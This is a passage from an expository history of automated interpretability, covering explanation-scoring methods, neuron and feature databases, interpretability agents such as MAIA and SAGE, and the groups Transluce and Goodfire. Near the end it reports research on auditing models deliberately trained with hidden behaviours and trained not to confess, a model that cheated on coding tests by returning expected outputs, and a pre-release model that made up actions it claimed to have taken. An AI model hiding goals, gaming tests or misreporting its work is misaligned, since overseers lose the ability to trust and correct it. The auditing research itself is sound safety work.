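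High scores are ambiguous as well, because a feature that fires on one word is easy to explain whether or not the network uses it. Bricken and colleagues found that features from a copy of their model with shuffled weights had a higher median automated score than those from the trained model, mainly for this reason. Their human ratings, which also took the output into account, favored the trained model.

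Choosing dictionaries by this score therefore favors features that a language model can easily describe. A different measure can reverse the ranking. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), SAE features had higher automated interpretability scores than the raw activations of DINO, an image model, but the raw activations did better on the paper's other measure of interpretability.

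## 2024: open pipelines and explanations for whole models

By mid-2024 researchers had dictionaries with millions of features, but explaining and scoring all of them with OpenAI's 2023 method would have cost too much. In July, EleutherAI released open-source code that did both for far less. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

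Most of the saving came from replacing simulation with an easier test. An explanation counted as good if a language model could use it to tell passages that activate a feature from passages that do not. This test took so little compute that researchers could run it on millions of features.

### Marked passages

In October, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI described the pipeline at length in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the subject model and recorded when each feature activated. In the larger dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, 15% of the features never activated on this text, so the pipeline had no examples to base explanations on.

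The explainer received 32-token excerpts with special marks around the active tokens. In an excerpt about a man who was "over the moon", for example, the marks surrounded those three words. This kept the text readable, unlike OpenAI's lists of tokens and activations.

Adding the activation values after each excerpt raised the median scores by only about 0.01. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made no significant difference, and in EleutherAI's July tests it led to vaguer explanations.

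### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scorer receives an explanation and five passages, and identifies which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, all the passages activate the feature, but some have marks around the active tokens and others around randomly chosen inactive ones. The scorer identifies which passages are marked correctly.

The table shows both tests for the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The scorer uses the explanation "the word stop", which is too broad. The passages are invented, and bold type stands for the marks.

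| Test | Passage | Correct answer | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Please don't stop now | Active | Active |
| Detection | The ferry leaves at noon | Not active | Not active |
| Detection | We met at the bus stop | Not active | Active |
| Fuzzing | Please don't **stop** now | Right marks | Right marks |
| Fuzzing | **Please** don't stop now | Wrong marks | Wrong marks |

The score is the scorer's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage. Guessing gives 0.5. Here the detection score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and the fuzzing score is 1.

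Only the bus stop passage exposes the error. EleutherAI's July tests used 20 random inactive passages per feature, and a sample that small will rarely include a passage like it. OpenAI's random excerpts had the same problem. Paulo and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. EleutherAI had experimented with a harder test, which would take the inactive passages from text that activates similar features, but left it for future work.

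Detection and fuzzing take much less compute than simulation because the scorer gives one answer per passage instead of one number per token. To score five passages, simulation used about 24,000 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens, while detection or fuzzing used under 800 input tokens and 12 output tokens. Smaller models could also do detection and fuzzing reliably.

The new tests ignore how strongly a feature is active. Paulo and colleagues argued that this loses little information, because a feature is zero on nearly all tokens. Predicting only whether the feature is active, and filling in its average strength when it is, could therefore account for most of the variation.

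### Agreement with simulation and with people

In July, the average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores. The paper reported separate correlations for 800 explanations, 0.74 for fuzzing and 0.46 for detection. Fuzzing correlates more strongly with simulation because both depend on which tokens are active.

A single explanation can still score very differently on different tests. One that described web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation. Marked web addresses are easy to tell from other marked words, but the simulator had to identify which parts of the address were active. Another explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection. It described the active tokens well enough, but such verbs appear in many kinds of passages.

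Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages. The correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so scores from fuzzing and detection, which need less compute, matched human ratings about as well as simulation scores did. But as in earlier studies, such ratings do little to reveal explanations that are too broad.

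### Top examples and the whole range

Because scoring took little compute, EleutherAI could compare ways of choosing the excerpts for the explainer. It found that explanations based only on top-activating examples were too narrow. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to "buffer" and similar words. Given only the top examples, the explainer described the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. Its explanation also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" when the excerpts covered the whole range of activation, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

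A wider sample can also make a pattern harder to find. For a feature that responds to descriptions of food, the explainer produced an explanation about prepositions and articles when given random activating excerpts, with a detection score of 0.54. Its explanation based on the most strongly activating excerpts was about food and leftovers, and scored 0.89.

On a test set of about 500 features, sampling examples from every level of activation gave a median fuzzing score of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for using only the top-activating examples. The median detection scores were 0.74 and 0.72. These gains are modest, and EleutherAI noted that some advantage was expected because the test passages also came from the whole activation range.

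### Surprisal, embedding and generation scores

EleutherAI proposed several other scores. Surprisal scoring uses the fact that a good explanation should make an activating passage easier to predict. For a passage $x$ and an explanation $z$, the gain is

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the passage and $\tilde z$ is the uninformative text "Various unrelated sentences". The score is the chance that a random activating passage has a larger gain than a random inactive one.

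Embedding scoring is cheaper still, at about $50 for 100,000 features. A small model turns the explanation and each passage into lists of numbers, and the passages whose lists are most similar to the explanation's should be the ones that activate the feature. Surprisal and embedding scores correlated only weakly with human judgments, at 0.34 and 0.32 respectively.

Generation scoring instead has a language model write ten passages that fit the explanation, and the program counts how many activate the feature. Like SASC, it can catch explanations that are too broad, which detection tends to miss. When EleutherAI tried it on 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, a significant fraction yielded no activating passages. Either those explanations left out necessary context or the model was bad at writing the passages.

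### Intervention scoring

All of these scores concern what activates a feature. Paulo and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of its input. For such features they developed intervention scoring, which works as follows:

1. The explainer sees ten prompts and, for each one, the next tokens that become more likely when the researchers raise the feature. It summarizes them in a short explanation $z$.
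2. On 30 other prompts, the subject model writes up to eight tokens with the feature raised and again without the change.
3. The scorer reads both texts and estimates how likely $z$ is as a description of each.

The score is the average difference

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the feature raised})] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})]$$

If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 2% after the changed text and 0.1% after the normal text, the difference in log probability is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. The researchers adjusted how far they raised each feature so that the model's predictions changed by about the same total amount for every feature.

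Features scored higher than random directions, and explanations scored higher than explanations shuffled between features. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, which suggests that some features that seem impossible to explain have effects that are easy to describe. But the test only shows what a feature can make the model write. The swaps Huang and colleagues used in 2023 were more demanding, because they tested whether the model relied on a neuron to complete a task.

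### Features, neurons and the price of testing

Paulo and colleagues used the pipeline to compare features with neurons. They counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token, so that neurons would be active about as rarely as features. The table gives median scores.

| What the explainer described | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features per layer | 0.76 | 0.74 |
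| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features per layer | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features per layer | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Explanations of the features scored much higher than explanations of the Llama neurons, which scored barely better than random explanations. This supported the case for sparse autoencoders, although *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) questioned what such scores measure.

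The choice of explainer made little difference above a certain size. Explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a person had median scores within about 0.01 of each other in both tests, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.70. The larger Llama, an open model, was good enough, at least by these measures.

The estimates of $1,300 and $8,500 probably cover very little testing. In July, EleutherAI estimated that Claude would cost $3,400 to explain a million features and another $2,540 to score the explanations on five passages each, or about $8,900 in total for 1.5 million features. At the paper's prices, which are for 100 passages per feature, running detection on 1.5 million features would cost about $8,800 with the larger Llama and $82,500 with Claude. Simulating one token at a time would cost about $280,000 even with Llama.

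Perhaps for this reason, researchers who adopted the pipeline often scored only a sample of features. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) used it to check autoencoders that each cover several layers. They scored 64 random features per autoencoder, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as both explainer and scorer.

### Every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

Cheaper models also made it practical to return to explaining individual neurons. In October 2024, the research group Transluce released explanations for all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept OpenAI's simulation score but trained small models to write and score the explanations.

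A neuron in this model multiplies two terms, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Choi and colleagues explained positive and negative activations separately. For instance, one neuron is strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative on text about places in the Pacific Northwest.

For each direction, the explainer wrote 25 candidate explanations from varying sets of 10 to 20 top-activating examples. The simulator then scored every candidate on 20 other top-activating passages and five random ones, and the program kept the highest-scoring one. Scores could vary widely, and five of the candidates for one neuron ranged from 0.01 to 0.86. The highest-scoring of these described word fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB", while another, which scored 0.08, described the neuron as responding to mentions of stability.

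Scoring this many candidates with a large simulator would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama to predict a value from 0 to 10 for every token at once. They did not yet have accurate explanations to train it on, so they first trained a simulator on randomly chosen candidates, used it to pick the best candidates for a new set of 2,000 neurons, and trained the final simulator on those candidates.

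The researchers improved the explainer by distillation, training a model on another model's best outputs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 candidate explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. With 50 candidates, the tuned model matched the score that the original would have needed about 150 to reach. They then trained the small Llama on the tuned model's highest-scoring explanations, and it did slightly better than the tuned GPT-4o-mini. The database still uses explanations by GPT-4o-mini, which the group could produce faster.

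The explanations cost $15,951 to write and $5,174 to score, a total of about $0.046 per neuron. That is around 50 times EleutherAI's estimated cost per feature with Llama, but it covers 50 candidate explanations per neuron, 25 for each direction, so the cost per candidate was about the same.

### Comparison with a human expert

Choi and colleagues compared their automated explanations with those of a co-author who had written the highest-scoring descriptions in a trial with four people. On 100 random neurons, the automated explanations had a mean score of 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The co-author could see the simulator's score and revise, but tried only about three explanations per neuron, while the program chose from 25. The whole procedure therefore outscored a person who spent 3.6 minutes per neuron, but this does not show that the explainer's individual explanations are better than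 a person's.

A simulator trained on automated explanations might favor their style. The group checked this by using the larger Llama, which they had not fine-tuned, as the simulator. The automated explanations still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34. But changing only the simulator had cut their score by more than a third, from 0.61 to 0.38, so the 0.61 can't be compared directly with the average of 0.15 for GPT-2's neurons in 2023.

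It also seems to conflict with the near-random scores that Paulo and colleagues reported for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. A likely reason is that Choi and colleagues tested mostly on top-activating passages, where even polysemantic neurons often seem to have a single meaning, while Paulo and colleagues drew passages from the whole range of activation. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that their explanations did not represent weaker activity. When they used the database to investigate the model's mistakes, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and concluded that they needed a score that measures precision.

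### Public dictionaries and Neuronpedia

Sparse autoencoders still took a lot of compute to train, which kept many researchers outside large companies from using them. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released a collection of them for its Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in *Gemma Scope* (2024) that training the collection took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Other developers followed with similar collections, most of which cover each layer's attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream. The Qwen team at Alibaba covered only the residual stream, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes.

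| Release | Subject models | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | Over 30 million |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 or 131,072 per dictionary |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Over 100 million for the 27B model alone |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | About 37 million |

The last two figures are calculated from the published sizes. They count every dictionary separately, even those that differ only in how many features are active at once, while the Gemma Scope figure counts each group of such variants once. Many of the features probably overlap, as Lieberum and colleagues noted about their own.

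The best-known place to look up these features is Neuronpedia, a website created by former Apple engineer Johnny Lin. Each feature has a page with its explanation, its top-activating examples and the output tokens it makes more likely. Visitors can test the feature on their own sentences, change its strength while the model writes, or request a new explanation. By 2026 they could search more than 50 million features and other directions by the meaning of their explanations or by entering text to see which ones it activates.

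Many models wrote the explanations. EleutherAI published explanations for Gemma Scope's dictionaries on the 9B model, and used the 70-billion-parameter Llama for most of its experiments. The Llama Scope team, at Fudan University, used GPT-4o, according to Feldhus and Kopf. On Neuronpedia, a Llama Scope feature can instead have an explanation that GPT-4o-mini wrote using OpenAI's 2023 prompt format. Two models may also explain the same feature differently. For one feature, Neuronpedia shows "-scale" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and "mentions of 'large-scale'" from OpenAI's o4-mini. The first would also cover "small-scale", so at most one can be exactly right.

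Published scores cover far fewer features than the dictionaries contain. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used a version of detection and reported results for the 1-billion-parameter model. Features that were active less often tended to score slightly higher. They also wrote that researchers had still not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality. By then, the DeepMind team had made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

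Researchers can also use a dictionary without written explanations. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a method that compares each feature's average activation on texts that have some property, such as being in Chinese, with its average on texts that lack it. The features with the largest differences are candidates for steering. In one example, a model began mixing Chinese into its English answer, and suppressing a single Chinese-language feature stopped this. The method works when researchers already know what they are looking for. They still need explanations to find out what else is in a dictionary, and many explanations have no score. Neuronpedia describes one Llama Scope feature as "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history", with the note "No Scores" underneath, so visitors have to read the examples to judge whether the description is right.

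## 2023 to 2026: agents that run their own experiments

An explainer that only reads the passages it is given cannot check its own guess. A person who suspected that "the word stop" was too broad an explanation would try "bus stop" and look at the activation. From 2023, researchers built interpretability agents to run this kind of test, using language models that choose their own inputs, observe the activations and decide what to test next. These researchers considered an explanation good if it survived attempts to refute it.

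An agent decides which experiment to run and when it has enough evidence. OpenAI's revision step and SASC had also used model-written sentences, but researchers fixed the order of the steps.

### Functions with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so it is hard to tell whether an agent's experiments have found it. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) therefore provides over 2,000 functions whose correct descriptions are known. Some do arithmetic or edit text. Others score how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, or map countries to their capitals except in one region.

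Their best agent used GPT-4, which could run a function on any input but could not see its code. For one function, the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 first tried six everyday words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. These results could not rule out vehicles in general. GPT-4 then tried other vehicles. "Bus" also scored 0.98 and "bicycle" 0.41, while "airplane", "boat" and "helicopter" scored almost zero. GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles.

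To grade such descriptions, a second model read each one and picked which of three examples belonged to the function, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table shows GPT-4's success rates.

| How GPT-4 got its inputs | Hidden concepts | Factual relations |
|---|---|---|
| It chose all of them | 56% | 78% |
| It received ten examples | 89% | 74% |
| It received ten examples, then chose more | 89% | 92% |

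On hidden concepts, an agent without examples did much worse than a model that was given ten examples and ran no experiments. The agent tended to start by testing words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. The examples were a generous hint, since two of the ten came from a list that people had written for that concept. But top-activating examples give a similar hint for real neurons, and most later agents started from them.

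GPT-4 also had to write programs that reproduce the numeric and text-editing functions, and succeeded for 33% and 23% of them. A numeric program $g$ counted as a success if its error relative to the true function $f$ was small enough:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]} < 0.1$$

One of the functions falls from 9.7 to 0.7 near $x = 5.7$. GPT-4 ran it on every whole number from −50 to 50, and the outputs clearly showed the drop, but GPT-4 then wrote that the drop lies between −6 and 0. This answer is wrong on so little of the tested range that its error is only about 0.04, which would pass.

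The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often missed small regions where a function behaved differently. Weaker models did worse, and Llama 2 often made up a function's outputs without running it.

### MAIA's experiments on a neuron

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, applied the idea to real neurons in image networks. Their agent, MAIA, used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. A typical run goes as follows:

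1. MAIA requests the 15 photographs that most activate the neuron, with the active regions highlighted.
2. It lists several hypotheses about what the neuron responds to.
3. It writes a short Python program that creates test images and measures the neuron's activation on each.
4. It revises the hypotheses and returns to step 3, or stops and writes a description and a short label.

For step 3, MAIA can generate an image from a text prompt with Stable Diffusion, or have another model edit an existing image. For one neuron that seemed to respond to bowties, it generated a bowtie on a pet and another on a child to test whether the wearer mattered. In another test, it added antelope horns to a horse. Ideally, such an edit changes only one thing in the picture, as in a controlled experiment.

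These experiments change only the input, so they do not show what the neuron contributes to the output. Atkinson and Feucht think researchers also need to intervene on the network.

### Predicted high and low activations

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three networks. They compared its labels with MILAN's and with those of eight interpretability researchers, who used the same tools on a quarter of the neurons. The researchers needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, and up to 39 for difficult ones.

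For each of the three labels, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven that should not, making a pool of 42. Another copy of GPT-4 then read one label at a time and chose the seven prompts from the pool that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. DALL-E 3 generated the images, and the researchers measured the neuron's activation on them.

The shared pool helps expose labels that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but one method's label mentions only trains. If another method's label mentions dogs, the pool contains dog pictures. GPT-4 may then choose these as pictures that should not activate the neuron, but they will activate it. If none of the methods' labels mention dogs, the test won't reveal the omission.

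The table gives the average activation on the pictures that should activate the neuron. It also includes CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks, but its advantage over CLIP-Dissect is clear only on DINO. A good label should predict low activations as well as high ones. On ResNet-152, the activation gap between pictures predicted to have high and low activations was 2.23 for CLIP-Dissect and 2.17 for MAIA. On CLIP, the gap was 1.81 for CLIP-Dissect and 1.66 for MAIA. On these two networks, MAIA's experiments therefore gave little or no improvement over CLIP-Dissect, which labels whole layers in minutes.

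In another test, crowd workers read a description of a neuron and chose which of four sets of real photographs strongly activated it. They were right 65% to 79% of the time with MAIA's descriptions, 48% to 66% with MILAN's and 70% to 85% with the researchers', depending on the network. This is better evidence that MAIA improves on MILAN, because it doesn't depend on GPT-4 or an image generator. It also suggests that people still described neurons better than MAIA did.

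Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons from an object detector so that they could compare descriptions with a known answer. Some of the neurons respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Judges who saw the true answer preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to a researcher's in 53%. The artificial neurons cover only concepts that the detector can recognize, which leaves out edges and abstract shapes.

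### Spurious features and classifier bias

MAIA's descriptions did have a practical use in one experiment, on a network that classifies four breeds of dog. In the training images, each breed usually appeared against a particular background, such as snow or a beach, but the pairings changed in the test images. The network classified 73.1% of the test images correctly.

Rott Shaham and colleagues picked the 50 most informative neurons in the final layer and had MAIA test each one. MAIA judged that 22 of them responded to a single breed whatever the background. A simple classifier trained on those 22 neurons, using images with the original pairings of breed and background, reached 83.7% accuracy. Accuracy was 78.6% with 23 neurons chosen from MILAN's labels and 75.7% with 22 chosen by a standard statistical method. When the statistical method could use images with balanced backgrounds, accuracy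 rose to 86.5%.

MAIA had no such images, but it could generate any breed on any background. Its instructions also listed the five backgrounds and defined a spurious neuron as one that depends on something other than the dog. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can test for a known kind of problem, but it gives less evidence about whether the agent would have suspected the problem unprompted.

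The group also asked MAIA to look for biases in an ImageNet classifier, meaning kinds of images within a class that get a lower probability than others. MAIA reported broad categories of such images for some classes and uniform behavior for others, such as flagpoles. The group did not report a success rate for this exploratory test.

### First guesses and unreliable tools

An agent that chooses its own experiments can choose ones that favor its first guess. MAIA sometimes generated one picture that activated a neuron more than any photograph had, then stopped and described that picture. In one run, the picture happened to show an underwater scene, which made MAIA's label for the neuron far too specific.

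The instructions may have made this worse. MAIA was supposed to update its hypotheses only if new images activated the neuron more strongly than earlier ones, but the best evidence against a hypothesis is an image that fits it and leaves the neuron inactive. MAIA could partly correct for this by having a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which had not been given the hypotheses, describe the images. Rott Shaham and colleagues still concluded that people need to supervise MAIA.

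Agents also depend on their tools. The image editor often failed to remove objects, so the group instructed MAIA to replace a bowtie with a plain shirt instead of deleting it. When they swapped Stable Diffusion for DALL-E 3, the average activation on pictures predicted to produce high activation rose from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152. They took this to mean that MAIA was limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them. Some of the gain may have occurred because DALL-E 3 also generated the test pictures.

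The group also tried two cheaper models in place of GPT-4V, and both did badly. One of them, Gemini 1.0 Pro, reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture that did not exist. Later models made the approach more practical. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and let the agent reuse results from earlier experiments in new code. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) had a compact version of MAIA, limited to 25 rounds, for models that researchers can run on their own computers.

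### SAGE and the features of language models

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, brought the experimental loop to SAE features in language models. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten top-activating passages from Neuronpedia and proposes four hypotheses. At least one must say what does not activate the feature, which is a direct guard against seeking only confirmation. GPT-5 then writes a test sentence for each hypothesis, and the program measures the feature's activation on it. Depending on the result, GPT-5 does one of four things:

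- It accepts the hypothesis if the activation is as strong as predicted.
- It rejects the hypothesis if repeated tests fail.
- It refines the wording if the match is partial.
- It keeps the hypothesis but writes a different test if the result contradicts the prediction, to find out why. Han and colleagues call this "refute", although the hypothesis survives for the time being.

A feature can end up with several accepted hypotheses, which the final explanation combines.

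SAGE improved the one-shot explanation of one feature in Qwen3-4B, which was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". It tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to the ending of "can't". The one-shot explanation of another feature linked it to thread synchronization in programs, and SAGE confirmed that locks in code activate it and that "He turned the lock on the door" does not.

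Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-shot method, using GPT-5 for both. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the explanation, that activate the feature at least half as strongly as its strongest known example. Averaged over the 12 layers they tested, it was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. The gap was smaller for predictive accuracy, a version of OpenAI's simulation score, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method.

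The larger gain is in generative accuracy, the measure that most resembles SAGE's own procedure, so some of it was to be expected. Like SASC's score, generative accuracy can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. The smaller gain in predictive accuracy is probably the fairer estimate of how much the explanations improved. It was measured on ten features per layer, 120 in all.

The sample was small because SAGE uses many tokens. With ten starting hypotheses, it used about 26,500 tokens per turn, and it usually needs several turns. One turn for each of the 16 million features in OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary would take over 400 billion tokens. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that methods based on activating examples, including agents, have to start again for every new dictionary. They instead trained a model to explain a feature directly from its direction.

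Another response is to explain fewer features. The agents in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) first search for features that mark a chosen category, such as French text, and then explain the ones with the largest effect. This saves a lot of compute, but researchers have to know which categories to look for.

### NeuronScope and several explanations per neuron

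Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons in *NeuronScope*, arguing that a single description of a polysemantic neuron is bound to be vague. NeuronScope has GPT-4o write broad explanations from top-activating passages and split them into separate conditions. It then groups conditions with similar meanings and refines one explanation per group over up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o writes eight new versions and a simulator scores them. Goodfire's research agents also returned to neurons later that year.

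NeuronScope found about five groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Refinement raised the correlation between simulated and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10 compared with NeuronScope's own unrefined explanations. This comparison doesn't test whether several explanations work better than one.

The groups may also overstate how many meanings a neuron has. For one Llama neuron, three of the six final explanations are about the "#" symbol or the start of a comment in code. None of the six covers words like "calculate", though an early explanation did.

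NeuronScope experiments less than MAIA or SAGE. It revises explanations based on how they score on existing text and never writes an input designed to prove an explanation wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even this revision process adds enough computation to make it hard to cover every neuron in a large model.

### Agents that audit a whole model

Other agents investigate a model's overall behavior, using explanations of its features as clues. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three auditing agents in July 2025. One, whose tools included a sparse autoencoder, had to find the hidden objective of a model that Anthropic had trained as a test. It succeeded in 13% of runs, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many runs. Like MAIA, it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Three of four human teams had earlier found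 the same objective.

Testing on a single model gives little evidence about which tools help. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

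With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had been trained less strongly against confessing it. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the same tools lowered average success by nearly 4 percentage points. The best tool across all models had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. It used no activations, and with it the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs.

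Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, with some exceptions. In one model that was subtly biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders and in 1 of 16 without. Features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better on this model, and with each of them the agent found the bias in 14 or 15 runs.

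Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence often didn't lead the agent to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test results. The autoencoder revealed a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent failed to turn the feature's explanation into a hypothesis worth testing and asked general questions about puzzles and code instead. The researchers think more capable agents may narrow this gap between finding evidence and using it.

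Anthropic reported a similar result in 2026. Agents read a transcript and judged whether a particular change to the prompt would affect the model's behavior. Some could also use a sparse autoencoder or a model that puts activations into words, such as a natural language autoencoder, but none of these agents did better than one that saw only the transcript.

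## 2024 to 2026: organizations built around interpretability

Until 2024, most automated interpretability research came from universities, large AI companies and EleutherAI. Then two new organizations, the nonprofit Transluce and the company Goodfire, took up the work. Transluce wanted explanations that would let outsiders check AI companies' models, while Goodfire wanted explanations that would help customers repair and improve their own models. EleutherAI and the website Neuronpedia supplied code and data that anyone could use for either purpose.

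### Transluce

Sarah Schwettmann and Jacob Steinhardt launched Transluce in October 2024. Schwettmann had worked on MILAN, FIND and MAIA at MIT. She did her PhD there with Josh Tenenbaum and Antonio Torralba, according to her profile at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Torralba also coauthored Network Dissection. Steinhardt is a Berkeley professor who previously worked as a research scientist at OpenAI, according to his SCAI conference biography.

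In its founding letter, Transluce argued that companies can't be the main judges of their own models' safety, because their commercial priorities conflict with that role. It planned to publish its tools and apply them first to open-weight models, so that anyone could check the analyses. It would then help AI companies and governments bring their internal assessments up to the same standard.

One of the first releases was Monitor, an interface built on the Llama neuron database. A user chats with Llama 3.1 8B and sees which neurons were most active, grouped by the meaning of their descriptions. The user can then suppress or strengthen a whole group and see how the answer changes.

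A commenter on the letter described using Monitor to investigate a counting error. When asked how many times the letter r occurs in "berry", Llama answered zero. Monitor showed groups of active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When those neurons were suppressed, Llama gave the right answer, two. This is a weak causal test of the descriptions, because it covers a single question and a user who tries several groups may find one that corrects the answer by chance.

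Another commenter warned that the public would "Goodhart" any metric it was given, optimizing the score at the expense of what it is supposed to measure. Publishing a test lets outsiders find mistakes in it, but it also lets a developer run the test on many versions of a model and report only the best result. The commenter pointed out that an evaluator who ran the test as a service would know how many attempts the developer had made.

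Transluce soon did a lot of work that doesn't involve models' internals. In April 2025 it reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. By the end of that year, its program Docent, which analyzes transcripts of AI agents, had users at more than 25 organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of the 16 reports from 2026 listed in Transluce's *Research*, 11 are evaluations or investigations of incidents, such as agents that tried to hack websites. The others include work on verbalizers for models with a trillion parameters.

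Access partly explains this shift. An outside group can test a closed model's behavior through its public interface, but it needs the weights, or the developer's cooperation, to read the activations. One reader of the founding letter asked how the tools could work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. Monitor's neuron descriptions cover only Llama.

Transluce gets most of its money from donations. *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* gives a target of $11 million for the year, with 60% to expand existing research. It puts earned revenue at about 20% of Transluce's funding. Donations let Transluce give its tools away, but many donors work for the companies it examines. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as personal gifts without conditions. It received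 nothing from AI developers as organizations.

The policy bars any funder from controlling what Transluce publishes, and it bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. These rules address direct pressure, but they can't rule out that Transluce will care what its donors think. Transluce must also disclose funding from a developer's competitors and their employees, for example when it evaluates OpenAI with money from people at Anthropic.

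### Goodfire

Eric Ho, Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam founded Goodfire in 2024. Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, a recruiting startup, and McGrath had started the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind. The company raised $7 million in a seed round, then $50 million in 2025 from investors that included Anthropic. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million, more than 13 times Transluce's annual target, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

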